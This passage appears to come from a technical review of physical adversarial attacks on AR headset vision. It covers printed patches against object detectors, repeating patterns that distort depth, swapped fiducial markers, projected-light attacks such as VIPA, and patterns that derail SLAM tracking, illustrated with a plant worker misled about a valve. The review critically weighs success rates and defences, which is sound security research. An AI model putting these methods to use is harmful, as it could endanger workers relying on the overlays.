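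| View of the patched bottle | YOLOv5's top prediction |
|---|---|
| Original bottle, 40 cm, straight on | Chair, 0.59 |
| Original bottle, 50 cm, 10 degrees to the side | TV monitor, 0.35 |
| A second bottle, 54 cm, straight on | Bottle, 0.41, wrong box |
| A third bottle, 54 cm, straight on | Bottle, 0.81, wrong box |

On a headset, the effect of these results would depend on the threshold. At 0.5, the worker's app would show only the chair and the last bottle, so the patch would in effect hide the other two objects, whatever label they received. The last bottle keeps its correct name, but its overlay would appear in the wrong place. The test has only one result per condition, so it shows that these errors can happen but not how often.

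A patch can also create a false detection, such as a second cooling-water valve on a bare wall. To do this, the attacker raises the detector's score for that label at the patch's position. The 2025 and 2026 tests with printed patterns described here measured hidden and mislabelled objects, so they don't show how well a printed patch would create a false valve.

### One patch, one table and a coloured lamp

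In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh changed one condition at a time to examine how printed patches fail. Their indoor scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They filmed it mainly with a 720p webcam and printed the patches on ordinary paper.

They made two kinds of patch, a global one for YOLOv3 and a local one for YOLOv5. A global patch can lie anywhere in the scene and is meant to suppress the detection of every object, while a local patch has to overlap the one object it is meant to hide. They report that the smallest local patch to clearly reduce the detector's confidence was 11 × 11 cm for the tennis racket and 7 × 7 cm for the other objects. The remaining results concern the global patch.

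The patch's effect grew strongly as its width increased from 12% to 30% of the image width. On the illustrative headset camera, a 20 cm patch fills 12% of the image width only when the wearer is about 1 m away. At 2 m it fills 6%, which is smaller than any size tested.

The patch was supposed to work anywhere, but when it was pasted digitally at different places in the image, it stopped hiding the racket once its edge was about 400 pixels from the racket's bounding box. The printed patch still worked when tipped or turned away from the camera by up to 40 degrees. But it failed when rotated more than 20 degrees in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked, even though its training had included rotations.

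The lighting tests are the most useful for anyone relying on simulations. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and brightened the room. Once the brightest parts of the image turned pure white, the detector performed as well as it did without a patch. Digitally brightening a stored image did not have this effect. A headset that adjusts its exposure automatically would avoid some of this overexposure, so a patch may work better against it than in this test.

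Coloured light produced a similar gap. The researchers compared a scene under a coloured lamp with a digital copy recoloured to match it as closely as possible. With the patch in view, YOLOv3's mean average precision (mAP) was 0.4 under the real lamp and 0.14 on the digital copy. mAP summarises how completely and accurately a detector finds objects, and a perfect score is 1. The printed patch also failed throughout the hue range from 200 to 300 degrees on the colour wheel (roughly blue to magenta), where the digital one kept working. An attacker who only simulates colour changes may therefore overestimate how well a printed patch will work.

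### Success rates at the distances of a headset wearer

No one appears to have published a test of a printed patch against the built-in recogniser of a headset on sale. The closest evidence comes from ordinary cameras used at distances from which a wearer might look at a valve.

Yuan and Zhang provide the most detailed figures from physical tests. To check their reconstructions, they printed patches for seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder) and took about 305 photographs per scene. An attack counted as successful only if a classifier gave the label they had chosen. They also digitally pasted each patch into a clean view from the same camera position, as many simpler evaluations do.

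| Distance | Angle from straight on | Success, printed patch | Success, pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% |

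Over all the photographs, the printed patches succeeded 45.3% of the time and the pasted ones 51.7%. These averages are close only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Close up and from the side, the pasted patches succeeded about 60% of the time, while the printed ones almost never worked. The 66.9% success rate at 1 to 3 m and more than 45 degrees is odd, since a steep angle should weaken the attack. There were only seven objects, so one or two may have supplied most of the photographs in that group.

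Yuan and Zhang optimised the patches on the same model they tested, so these rates assume a white-box attacker. The model was also a classifier, whereas the worker's app uses a detector.

Yan and colleagues tested detection with volunteers wearing a 24 cm patch. They made 20 attempts at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 m) and three angles (straight on and 30 degrees to either side). The patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, and most consistently from straight on. These distances are very short for a surveillance camera but realistic for someone standing at a valve wall. The paper doesn't name the detector used in this test, so it is unclear whether the attack had to transfer to a new model.

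Tests over longer distances mostly show patches becoming less effective. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers filmed a printed patch with an iPhone 16 Pro and found that the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 m. The patch also worked less well in brighter light. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found the same general decline, but with large spikes in effectiveness at some distances, so a patch that fails at 3 m may still work at 4 m.

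These results are most relevant to a Quest app that uses a free detector such as YOLOv5 unchanged and sees valves from similar distances. The success rate on that app could still be higher or lower, because the headset's camera and image processing differ from those in the tests.

To work against a private model, such as the ones behind Apple's Visual Intelligence, the patch would also have to transfer from the model it was made on. Schack and colleagues describe their patches as specific to one detector. Yan and colleagues report good transfer between eight detectors, including several YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN, but they tested this by adding the patch digitally to stored images.

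### Patterns that upset depth estimates

A headset can label an object correctly and still place the label at the wrong distance. Headsets that measure depth with two cameras have to find the same point in both images, and a repeating pattern creates several plausible matches.

In the earlier camera pair, a valve 2 m away shifts by 25.6 pixels between the images. If someone covers the valve with stripes that repeat every 2 cm, the pattern repeats every 8 pixels in the images. The software may then match a stripe to its neighbour and find a shift of 17.6 pixels, which corresponds to a depth of 2.9 m. If it matches the stripe one further along, the shift is 9.6 pixels and the depth is 5.3 m.

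Modern depth models use the surroundings to rule out many such mistakes. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) digitally placed a simple repeating patch 7 m away, and the model RAFT-Stereo estimated 7.1 m. Adding horizontal and vertical gaps between the repeated elements doubled the estimate to 14.1 m. They then optimised the elements and gaps together and printed the result at 0.89 × 1.26 m.

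In the physical test, RAFT-Stereo and other models generally overestimated the distance to the poster, but the errors were smaller than in the digital tests. Xing and colleagues attribute the smaller errors to changes in light and their improvised stereo camera, a single iPhone moved 30 cm between two photographs. The patch also disturbed the depth image from an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera, including when they rotated it. They show these physical results as images without success rates, so the attack's reliability is unknown.

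In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) described patches by nine properties, such as shape, colour and repetition, instead of optimising individual pixels. They used reinforcement learning to search about 44,000 combinations of these properties. The successful patterns had many holes, repeated blocks and sharp texture, and they worked without EOT. The team reports that, in tests with a driving simulator and a small ground vehicle, more than 40% of the depth estimates on a patch could be wrong even in low light, while patches optimised pixel by pixel had almost no effect.

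An estimate counts as wrong here if the estimated shift between the two images is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. For the camera pair above, a 3-pixel error at 2 m could change the depth by about 27 cm. That would visibly misplace an arrow, but it is much too small to make the valve disappear. Models that estimate depth from a single image are also vulnerable. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used projected light instead of print to make parts of objects disappear from the depth estimate.

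### Swapping the markers that anchor overlays

Some industrial apps use printed markers instead of object recognition. AprilTag and ArUco, the common square markers, encode a number in a grid of black and white cells. The software finds the square's outline, reads the cells to get the number, and uses the four corners to work out where the marker is relative to the camera.

A computed perturbation is of little use here because these marker systems can correct reading errors and use codes that differ in as many cells as possible (*Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers*, 2025). If any two valid codes differ in at least 11 cells, the software can correct up to five misread cells without confusing two markers. *A Practical Evaluation of Commercial Industrial Augmented Reality Systems* (2024), which evaluates equipment for a shipyard, recommends codes that differ in many cells for the same reason.

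None of this stops an attacker from printing a perfect copy of a different valid marker. If the attacker tapes the cooling-water marker over the one on the drain valve, the software reads it correctly but displays the wrong name on the valve. The attacker can also change the marker's size. An app that expects a marker 10 cm wide will place an 8 cm copy at 2.5 m when it is really 2 m away.

*Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021) warns that fake markers could mislead a robot or an augmented reality device. *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks* (Li, 2025) proposes adjustable tags instead of fixed ones in public places. Neither reports an attack on a headset, and there appears to be no published test of one against overlay markers. Because swapping in a copied marker is so simple, the missing test matters less here than for computed patches.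 An app that trusts any valid marker will accept the copy unless it also checks the marker's position against a map of the plant.

### Does head movement help the attacker or the defender?

Head movement gives the attacker more viewpoints from which a patch might work. But if the app waits until several frames give the same result, the patch has to keep working while the view changes.

The benefit of waiting depends on how different the frames are. Suppose a patch fools the detector in 30% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of it fooling the detector in five in a row would be only 0.24%. But five frames taken within a sixth of a second show almost the same view, so the detector will often be right in all of them or wrong in all of them. An app gains more from comparing frames taken a step apart.

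In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed from a car as it approached a person with an A4 patch on the chest, starting 20 m away. Once the car was within 4 m, YOLOv4-tiny missed the person continuously for more than 2 seconds. The car must have averaged less than 2 m a second then, roughly a fast walk. At 30 frames a second, the detector failed on more than 60 consecutive frames, so a vote among five or ten neighbouring frames would have missed the person too.

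The car drove straight at the patch, so the distance changed but the angle hardly did. A headset wearer moves less predictably. Turning her head mostly shifts the patch within the image, whereas walking around the valve changes the viewing angle. Tilting her head towards her shoulder rotates the whole image, and a tilt of more than 20 degrees would have defeated the global patch of Schack and colleagues. However, Yuan and Zhang found that such rotation had only a weak effect on their patches, so a defender can't rely on head tilt to stop an attack.

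*The Translucent Patch* describes a pattern printed on transparent film that the attacker sticks onto the camera lens, so it stays in the same part of every frame even when the camera moves. But the attacker has to get hold of the headset, and the wearer of a passthrough device might notice the marks.

Camera movement helps the defender least when the worker asks an assistant a question and the device sends a single photo. She will probably walk up to the valve and face it before asking. Yuan and Zhang's printed patches reached success rates of just over 60% when viewed from less than 3 m away and nearly straight on.

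## Patterns projected as light

An attacker with a projector can shine a pattern onto the drain valve from across the room, switching it on as the worker approaches and off when she leaves. A printed patch, by contrast, stays on the wall where anyone can find it. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) point out in *SLAP* that projection also lets an attacker target one victim and spare everyone else. They projected patterns onto stop signs, and in lighting that favoured the attack, the detectors missed the sign in over 99% of camera frames.

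### What a projector can and can't change

An attacker can't simply compute a digital perturbation and project it, because the projector, the surface and the camera all alter the colours on the way. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, describe this for each point on the object as

*g* = *V M*(*f*) + *b*

where *f* is the colour sent to the projector and *g* is the colour the camera records. *M* is the projector's response curve, since doubling the input doesn't double the light. The matrix *V* describes how the surface and camera mix red, green and blue, and *b* is the contribution of the room's own light.

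In an invented example for one colour, room light alone gives a point on the valve a brightness of 0.30, and the projector at full power adds 0.40. Because a projector can only add light, the attacker starts from a uniform grey beam at half power, which gives 0.50, and raises or lowers the brightness from there. The reachable range is 0.30 to 0.70. If dark paint reflects only a quarter as much, the range shrinks to between 0.075 and 0.175. A digital attack might require 0.25 at that point, which no projector setting would produce.

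Gnanasambandam and colleagues built these limits into their method, OPAD. It estimates the response of the projector and scene from six photographs, runs an ordinary attack such as PGD, and after each step limits the pattern to what the projector can produce. When they tried to get a book misclassified under 15 other labels, OPAD succeeded for 10 of them, while an earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole scene succeeded for three.

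Targeted attacks worked in 31 of 64 attempts across four objects, but success depended heavily on the material. All 16 attacks on a cardigan worked, compared with only eight on a basketball, four on a mug and three on a teddy bear. Shiny or strongly coloured surfaces limit how much the attacker can change their appearance, so a polished brass valve with a bright red handle would probably be a difficult target. Gnanasambandam and colleagues concluded that an attacker can't make the pattern unnoticeable, because it has to be strong enough to survive the losses along the way.

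In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) projected a pattern onto the real object, photographed the result, adjusted the pattern and repeated, so they did not need a model of the optics. The resulting pattern hid a cup that a printed sticker had failed to hide. The method worked better on light surfaces and assumes that the target stays still.

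A much cruder attack also works, in which the attacker projects plain coloured light onto an object. *Adversarial Color Projection* (Hu, 2022) reports success rates of 100% indoors and 82.14% outdoors for this method, without access to the model's parameters. Anyone nearby would see the colour, though.

### Why the camera's position matters

*SPAA* (Huang and Ling, 2020) replaced the equation with a neural network to make the pattern fainter. Huang and Ling projected 500 colourful images onto a scene, photographed each one, and trained the network to predict the photograph from the projected image. The attacker can then compute gradients through the network, as if the projector and camera were extra layers of the classifier. The network also accounts for shadows, whereas a simpler method they tested put part of its pattern in the shadow of a bucket, where the projector's light couldn't reach.

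SPAA alternates between strengthening the attack and making the pattern fainter. It makes the pattern fainter only when the confidence score for the wrong label is high enough and the pattern exceeds a minimum strength. In 13 set-ups at a distance of about 1.5 m, untargeted attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time and targeted ones 42% to 98%, depending on the classifier and the permitted strength.

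But the network predicts the photograph from only one camera position. If the camera moves, an object in front may hide light that falls on the background, and other parts of the pattern may leave the frame. On a solid object such as a valve, the pattern also stretches and folds differently from each side.

In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by concentrating the pattern on the parts of the object that classifiers rely on most. They also optimised one pattern against three classifiers together. In tests on 10 objects with seven camera settings, including turns of 15 and 30 degrees to either side, CAPAA succeeded 82.02% of the time, compared with 64.68% for SPAA.

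However, a version of CAPAA that didn't concentrate the pattern also reached 82.02%. When the researchers concentrated the pattern but attacked one classifier at a time, the rate fell to 61.75%. The improvement therefore came from attacking several classifiers together, while concentrating the pattern mainly made it fainter. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CAPAA still depends on the camera's position, because it simulates only one.

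### One pattern for 18 viewpoints

Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, simulate many viewing positions. They photograph the scene from 18 viewpoints while the projector shows black, white, grey, a calibration pattern and a coloured pattern. From these photographs they build a 3D model out of small, soft-edged discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. Each disc has its own position, size, colour, opacity and roughness. The model separates the surface from the light falling on it, so it can render a picture *R*(*x*, *v*) of the scene from any viewpoint *v* under any projected pattern *x*.

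For an untargeted attack, VIPA looks for the single pattern *x* that minimises

(1/18) Σᵥ Σₖ *ωₖ zₖ*(*R*(*x*, *v*)) + *S*(*x*)

Here *zₖ* is the raw score that classifier *k* gives the correct label, and *ωₖ* is that classifier's weight. *S* measures how much the pattern visibly changes the scene compared with plain grey light. A single pattern has to lower the correct label's score across 18 views and three classifiers while changing the scene as little as possible. The averaging is the same as in expectation over transformation, applied to rendered views of a real scene. A targeted attack replaces the first part with one that raises the probability of the chosen label.

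The search takes 30 rounds. In each one, VIPA checks every classifier from every view. If any of them falls short of the required confidence, or the colours have changed less than a set minimum, it strengthens the attack. Otherwise it makes the pattern fainter. (The published pseudocode has a sign error in the strengthening step, which would make the classifiers more certain of the correct label if a programmer copied it exactly. The equations have the right sign.)

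### Results from 20 new viewpoints

The five test scenes contained objects labelled as a wardrobe, an envelope, hair spray, a jersey and a water jug. Han and colleagues photographed each scene from 20 positions they hadn't used for the optimisation and gave the pictures to the three classifiers they had optimised against. They repeated this at three strength settings, which makes 180 trials per scene for each kind of attack.

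| Method | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Colour change, untargeted (ΔE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.33% | 7.22% | 1.58–1.94 |
| CAPAA | 56.89% | 18.78% | 1.64 |
| VIPA, separate pattern for each classifier | 67.11% | 21.78% | 1.53–1.54 |
| VIPA, one pattern for all three | 74.89% | 32.00% | 1.58–1.59 |

ΔE estimates how different two colours look to a person. VIPA's patterns were about as faint as the others, so its advantage doesn't come from brighter light. But the three strength settings produced almost identical colour changes for VIPA, so the 180 trials are closer to 60 trials repeated three times.

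SPAA did much better in its original test, where the camera stayed in one place, some of the classifiers were different, and the patterns were more visible, with a ΔE of 2.6 to 4.8. The change of viewpoint therefore can't explain all of the drop to 58.33%.

Success also depended on the object and on which wrong label the attacker wanted. VIPA's untargeted success rate ranged from 63.33% for the hair spray to 91.11% for the jersey. In targeted attacks, it got the jersey classified as a sweatshirt in 55.56% of trials, but the water jug as a coffeepot in only 17.78%. In a separate example, no method got a teddy bear classified as sunscreen. The attacker at the valve wall needs a targeted attack. The similarity between two valves may help, but nobody has tested such a pair.

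Another weakness of the untargeted rates is that natural errors may inflate them. Han and colleagues treat the label each classifier gives most often under plain grey light as correct. Any other label counts as a success, even if the classifier would have given it from the same position without the attack. They don't exclude such views or report how common they are. They tested all the methods on the same views, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. Targeted rates are less affected, because a natural error counts only if it happens to match the attacker's chosen label.

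### How much do extra viewpoints help?

Han and colleagues also varied the number of views in the optimisation. They built three new scenes for this test because they had dismantled the original ones.

| Views in the optimisation | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% |
| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% |
| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% |

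This is the clearest evidence that optimising over several views helps, since the rest of the method stayed the same. The rates were still rising at 18 views. Han and colleagues report that taking photographs from more positions can make the 3D reconstruction fail. However, an attacker could in principle render extra views from the finished model instead.

The new scenes were also easier to attack. With 18 views, the untargeted rate was 90.93% in the new scenes and 74.89% in the main test. This 16-point gap is about as large as VIPA's lead over SPAA, so a result from three or five scenes is weak evidence of the rate on another object.

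### From a DSLR to a headset

All these photographs were taken with a Canon DSLR. The main paper lists full camera positions only for the envelope, which was photographed from 0.63 to 0.75 m away and at angles of up to 57 degrees to one side. That is a wide range of angles, but a worker may look at a valve from 2 m away. At that distance, the valve would appear only about a third as wide in the image as it would from where the envelope was photographed, and much of a faint pattern could disappear.

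The camera also waited 200 milliseconds after each change of pattern before taking a picture. A headset films continuously while the wearer moves, and this movement adds blur. The wearer may step into the beam if the projector is behind her, although an attacker could avoid this by mounting the projector high up or to one side.

To prepare the attack at the scene, VIPA needs time to take photographs, about 15 minutes to train the 3D model, and another 30 to 45 minutes to compute the pattern. The object has to stay still throughout, and Han and colleagues report that even a slight movement often forced them to start again. Valves bolted to a wall stay in place, but turning a handle would change the surface that the pattern was made for. The 3D model came out wrong for dark objects and complicated shapes, such as a plant with dense leaves.

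The attacker may not have access to the headset's vision model. VIPA's published tests use only the three classifiers it was optimised against. On four classifiers it wasn't optimised against, CAPAA's success rate was between 29% and 58%, only two to four percentage points above SPAA's. Lovisotto and colleagues had more success with stronger patterns, which transferred to Google's Vision service in up to 100% of cases.

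It is also uncertain whether a wearer would notice the pattern. Han and colleagues measured its visibility with formulas such as ΔE and didn't ask any viewers. They also compared the pattern with the scene under grey projector light, not with the projector off, so a worker might miss the pattern but still notice a beam of light on the drain valve.

VIPA's tests didn't include bright surroundings, which weaken any projected pattern. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of a 2,000-lumen projector that adds 2,000 lux over one square metre. In an office with 500 lux of ambient light, it can make one spot up to five times as bright as an equally reflective spot beside it. On a sunny day with 18,000 lux, it can make the spot at most 11% brighter than its neighbour. That may be enough for a faint pattern, but it leaves the attacker little room to compensate for dark paint or a weak camera.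 Huang and Ling also list sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation of SPAA.

Han and colleagues didn't test a defence either. Lovisotto and colleagues tried SentiNet, which looks for a small region that dominates the model's decision, as a sticker would. Their projections covered the whole sign and evaded SentiNet more than 95% of the time. Adversarial training stopped up to 80% of the attacks but made the models less accurate on ordinary images. For a fixed installation such as the valve wall, Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest constantly lighting the object with a known pattern, or making its key features so bright that extra light hardly changes them in the image. They didn't test either idea, and the second could make the valve's tag harder for the worker's camera to read.

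## Visual patterns that mislead position tracking and shared maps

A pattern near the valve wall can also disturb the headset's estimate of its position, so that correct labels appear in the wrong places. Researchers have tested visual attacks on tracking with a car, a wheeled robot, a fixed camera and recorded videos. They have tested attacks on shared maps on phones. None of these tests targeted a headset. The tracking systems tested relied on cameras, whereas headsets combine them with motion sensors.

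### What a false pattern can do at each step of SLAM

SLAM starts by finding keypoints. Most of the experiments below use a version of ORB-SLAM, an open-source program that finds them with a test called FAST. FAST compares a pixel with a ring of 16 pixels around it and counts it as a corner if nine in a row are all clearly brighter or all clearly darker than it (Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*). A sheet of sharp black and white dots passes this test at many points, so on a bare wall it can supply most of the keypoints in the frame.

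To match keypoints between frames, the software computes a short code from the pixels around each one and finds the most similar code in the next frame. The corner of a pipe bracket has a fairly distinctive code, but identical dots have almost identical codes, so camera noise can determine which dot the software picks.

Some matches are wrong even without an attack, and the software tries to reject them. The usual method is RANSAC (random sample consensus), which picks a few matches at random, computes the camera movement they imply and counts how many other matches fit it. After many rounds, it keeps the movement that fits the most matches and discards the matches that don't fit.

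The remaining matches go into the sum of squared errors that the software minimises to find the pose. Suppose 70 matches are consistent with a still image, while 30 false ones that RANSAC failed to remove are consistent with a shift of 10 pixels. A plain least-squares fit gives a shift of about 3 pixels. With a focal length of 763 pixels, this equals a false head turn of 0.2 degrees. If this happened in every frame at 30 frames a second, the accumulated error would reach 5 degrees in under a second.

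At loop closure, a false pattern can make two different places look like one. As a simplified example, the worker walks 10 m down a corridor, and the software stores the walk as 20 steps of 0.5 m. Identical posters hang at both ends, so the software wrongly matches the end of the corridor to the start. If this match carries the same weight as each stored step, the software changes the length *d* of every step to minimise

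20(*d* − 0.5)² + (20*d*)²

The best value is 2.4 cm, so the corridor shrinks from 10 m to 48 cm on the map. Real programs check the geometry before they close a loop and may give the match less weight, but one false closure can still distort a large part of the map.

### Why a vote doesn't always remove false matches

RANSAC works well when the false matches are inconsistent with one another. Suppose a frame has 40 correct matches on pipes and brackets and 60 false ones on a printed grid of dots. If the false matches point in random directions, hardly any two imply the same movement, so RANSAC easily finds the movement that fits the 40 correct ones.

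Now suppose the dots are 16 pixels apart and the worker turns her head, shifting the image 12 pixels to the left. Each dot is now 4 pixels from where its left-hand neighbour was in the previous frame. Software that matches each dot to the nearest identical one will choose the wrong dot and calculate a shift of 4 pixels to the right. The same effect makes wheels appear to turn backwards in films. Except for a few at the edge, the 60 false matches all agree, so RANSAC keeps them and throws out the 40 correct ones.

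Running RANSAC for longer doesn't help. If each round draws three matches, all three are false in 22% of rounds and correct in 6%, so RANSAC soon samples both groups and chooses the larger one. A good prediction of where each dot should appear does help. In this example, a prediction within 8 pixels of the truth would select the right dot.

In *Adversary is on the Road* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues placed a pattern of repeated dots at the roadside and drove a car running ORB-SLAM2 past it. The software matched keypoints outside the pattern correctly but failed to match those inside it, even with RANSAC filtering the matches. They don't report whether the false matches were consistent with a single movement, so the test confirms the mismatches but not exactly how they got past RANSAC.

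### From a giant billboard to a patch on a bin

Patches against camera-based tracking date back to at least 2022. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues attacked a neural network for visual odometry, which estimates movement from frame to frame without correcting it against a map. They used PGD to find one patch that increased the position error over many flight paths, and report that random patterns had little effect. In their rendered street scenes, the patch was a 30 m square on the side of a building and filled about 22% of the image on average. They also calculated how a smaller patch would look in indoor footage from a DJI Tello drone.

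Chen and colleagues wanted a patch that looked like an ordinary advertisement. Their first neural network blends black and white dots into a poster. One part of its loss preserves the poster's shapes, while another makes the fine texture resemble the dots. A second network then adjusts the patch using video the attacker films at the site with the same kind of camera as the victim's. Without this adjustment, the patches had only a slight effect. The attacker doesn't need the victim's frames or the internal details of their system.

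The outdoor tests used a camera mounted on a BMW X3 and ran five SLAM programs on routes of 20 to 80 m. The indoor tests used a small wheeled robot on routes of 5 to 20 m. The table gives ORB-SLAM3's root-mean-square position error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

| Place | Platform | Error without patch | Error with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural area | Car | 13.92 m | 25.40 m |
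| Corridor | Robot | 1.52 m | 7.02 m |
| Classroom | Robot | 1.46 m | 5.96 m |
| Library | Robot | 2.59 m | 5.81 m |
| Shopping mall | Robot | 2.19 m | 4.77 m |
| Office | Robot | 1.37 m | 3.26 m |

In a separate demonstration, researchers stuck a patch about 30 cm wide on a bin in a corridor 2 m wide. A robot was supposed to drive 8.5 m straight ahead, but its map bent after the patch came into view, and the robot steered into the wall.

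Even without a patch, the robot's tracking was off by more than a metre, much worse than a working headset's. An error that large would make a headset useless, because an arrow would miss the valve wall altogether. The increase in error in the corridor therefore can't be used to predict how much a headset's error would grow, either as a ratio or as a distance.

On the road, patches about 50 cm wide had much less effect than those of 75 cm or 1 m. Roadside patches caused larger errors than those straight ahead, which Chen and colleagues attribute to how quickly roadside objects move through the image. A poster that the worker walks past might similarly do more harm than one she walks towards.

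Their headline figure of 713% matches a test in which they digitally inserted patches into KITTI, a set of recordings made from a car. The error of one program, DynaSLAM, rose from 3.25 to 23.20 m, about 7.1 times the original and an increase of 614%. The 713% figure didn't come from the tests with real posters.

### A defence that looks for dense texture

Chen and colleagues also built a defence that converts each frame into a map of its texture, where the patch stands out as unusually dense. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal examples, then flags the regions it reproduces badly. When it raises an alarm, the SLAM program gives suspicious keypoints less influence by replacing each squared error *E* with

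(*r*/μ)² log(1 + (μ/*r*)² *E*)

Here *r* is the keypoint's reliability and μ is a constant. For a keypoint that is 3 pixels off, *E* is 9. With *r*/μ = 3, the term is 6.2, but with *r*/μ = 0.5 it is only 0.9, so an unreliable keypoint pulls much less on the pose. (The paper states that *r* increases with the density of nearby keypoints. That would give the dots more influence, so *r* presumably has to decrease with density.)

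In 100 driving scenarios, the defence detected 36 of 38 attacks and raised no false alarms in the 62 without an attack. With only 62 such trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. Road tests are also weak evidence of how the defence would perform in a plant, where perforated panels and cable trays have dense, regular texture.

Detecting an attack didn't restore normal tracking. In the corridor, the defence reduced ORB-SLAM3's error from 7.64 to 4.77 m, still about three times the 1.52 m measured without a patch. It also kept ORB-SLAM2 from losing its position altogether in the corridor and the city centre. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a patch with more natural texture could evade the detector, but they didn't test one.

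### Noise against a learned keypoint detector

Some newer SLAM systems find keypoints with a neural network instead of a fixed test such as FAST. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025), Gkeka, Sun and colleagues attacked one such system, GCN-SLAM, without using its parameters. They computed FGSM perturbations on an ordinary image classifier and added them to the frames before GCN-SLAM received them. The frames came from TUM, a public collection of indoor videos with depth images.

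| TUM recording | Frames without a pose, no attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0% | 75.7% | 75.8% |
| fr1_room | 0% | 0% | 38.5% |
| fr1_floor | 14.0% | 14.7% | 26.8% |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| fr1_desk | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The often-quoted result of 76% therefore comes from one recording. The two desk recordings, in which the camera makes small movements around cluttered desks, were hardly affected at these strengths. Someone standing at a valve wall moves more like the camera in the desk recordings, while someone looking around a room moves more like the camera in the other three.

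If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.10 allows changes of about 25 brightness steps, compared with two in the earlier digital example. Gkeka and colleagues found that the noise shifted keypoints to different places in consecutive frames, which makes them hard to match. Random noise of equal strength might do some of the same damage, but they report no test of this. The missing test matters more because perturbations from three different classifiers had very similar effects.

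Depth images were more fragile. When they were perturbed, GCN-SLAM failed to estimate a pose for any frame. To carry out either attack on a headset, an attacker would have to change the frames before the system's own tracking software reads them. Altering only an app's copy of the camera images would not be enough.

### Phantom Path: a moving pattern and a still camera

A moving pattern gives the attacker some control over the direction of the error. If most keypoints in the image drift downwards, the simplest explanation is that the camera is moving up. SLAM can't distinguish this camera motion from a moving pattern using the camera images alone. Projectors, used in the previous section to change an object's label, here play a video that creates the false movement.

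Ebine and colleagues call their version Phantom Path. They pointed a stationary Intel RealSense D435i camera at a screen 0.8 to 1.3 m away and projected high-contrast patterns that moved steadily in one direction. After 30 seconds, ORB-SLAM3 had computed a camera movement of 124 to 252 m. The attack worked both at noon and at night.

One of the three patterns, a checkerboard, had no effect because ORB-SLAM3 never started. Where four squares meet, the ring of 16 pixels that FAST checks splits into four short stretches of light and dark, so it never contains the nine matching pixels in a row needed for a corner. FAST found no corners in the checkerboard, compared with about 11,400 per frame in the best pattern. A repeated texture can therefore cause false matches only if the software detects its elements as keypoints.

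The test shows that the software followed the video, but the figure of 252 m is hard to interpret as a distance. At true scale, the pattern would have had to move at 8.4 m a second on a screen less than a metre from the camera. The paper doesn't give the pattern's speed or say whether ORB-SLAM3 used the camera's depth data. Without depth data or other information about size, a single camera can recover the shape of a path but not its length.

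The effect also depended on how much of the view the screen filled. In a simulated version of the test, the most effective pattern caused a false movement of 81 m when the screen covered 54% of the view. At 46%, the false movement fell to 12.7 m and the software lost track of its position midway. Another pattern still caused an error of 92.6 m at 46%, so half the view is only a rough threshold.

The drone existed only in simulation. It took off 60 m from a 9 × 12 m screen and tried to follow a path 3 m above the ground. As the video moved downwards, ORB-SLAM3 computed that the drone was too high, and the controller steered it down. The paper reports a drop of about 70 m in the results and about 60 m in the conclusion. Since the drone started on the ground, it must have passed through the simulated floor, whereas a real drone would have crashed after falling a few metres.

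Zhang and Mori, in *DAP*, also moved the content of a patch in a fixed direction and reported serious errors in visual odometry, again in simulation. Ebine and colleagues suggest adding motion sensors or lidar and ignoring moving objects in the image as defences, but they didn't test these. The worker would most plausibly encounter such a pattern on a large video wall, and she would have to stand close to it.

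### Recognising a place from one image

When the worker puts her headset on in the morning, it has no previous frame to compare with the current one, but visual place recognition can supply a starting position. A neural network turns the current image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and compares it with the vectors of stored images whose locations are known. The location of the closest match becomes the estimated position. SLAM programs use the same kind of comparison to suggest loop closures.

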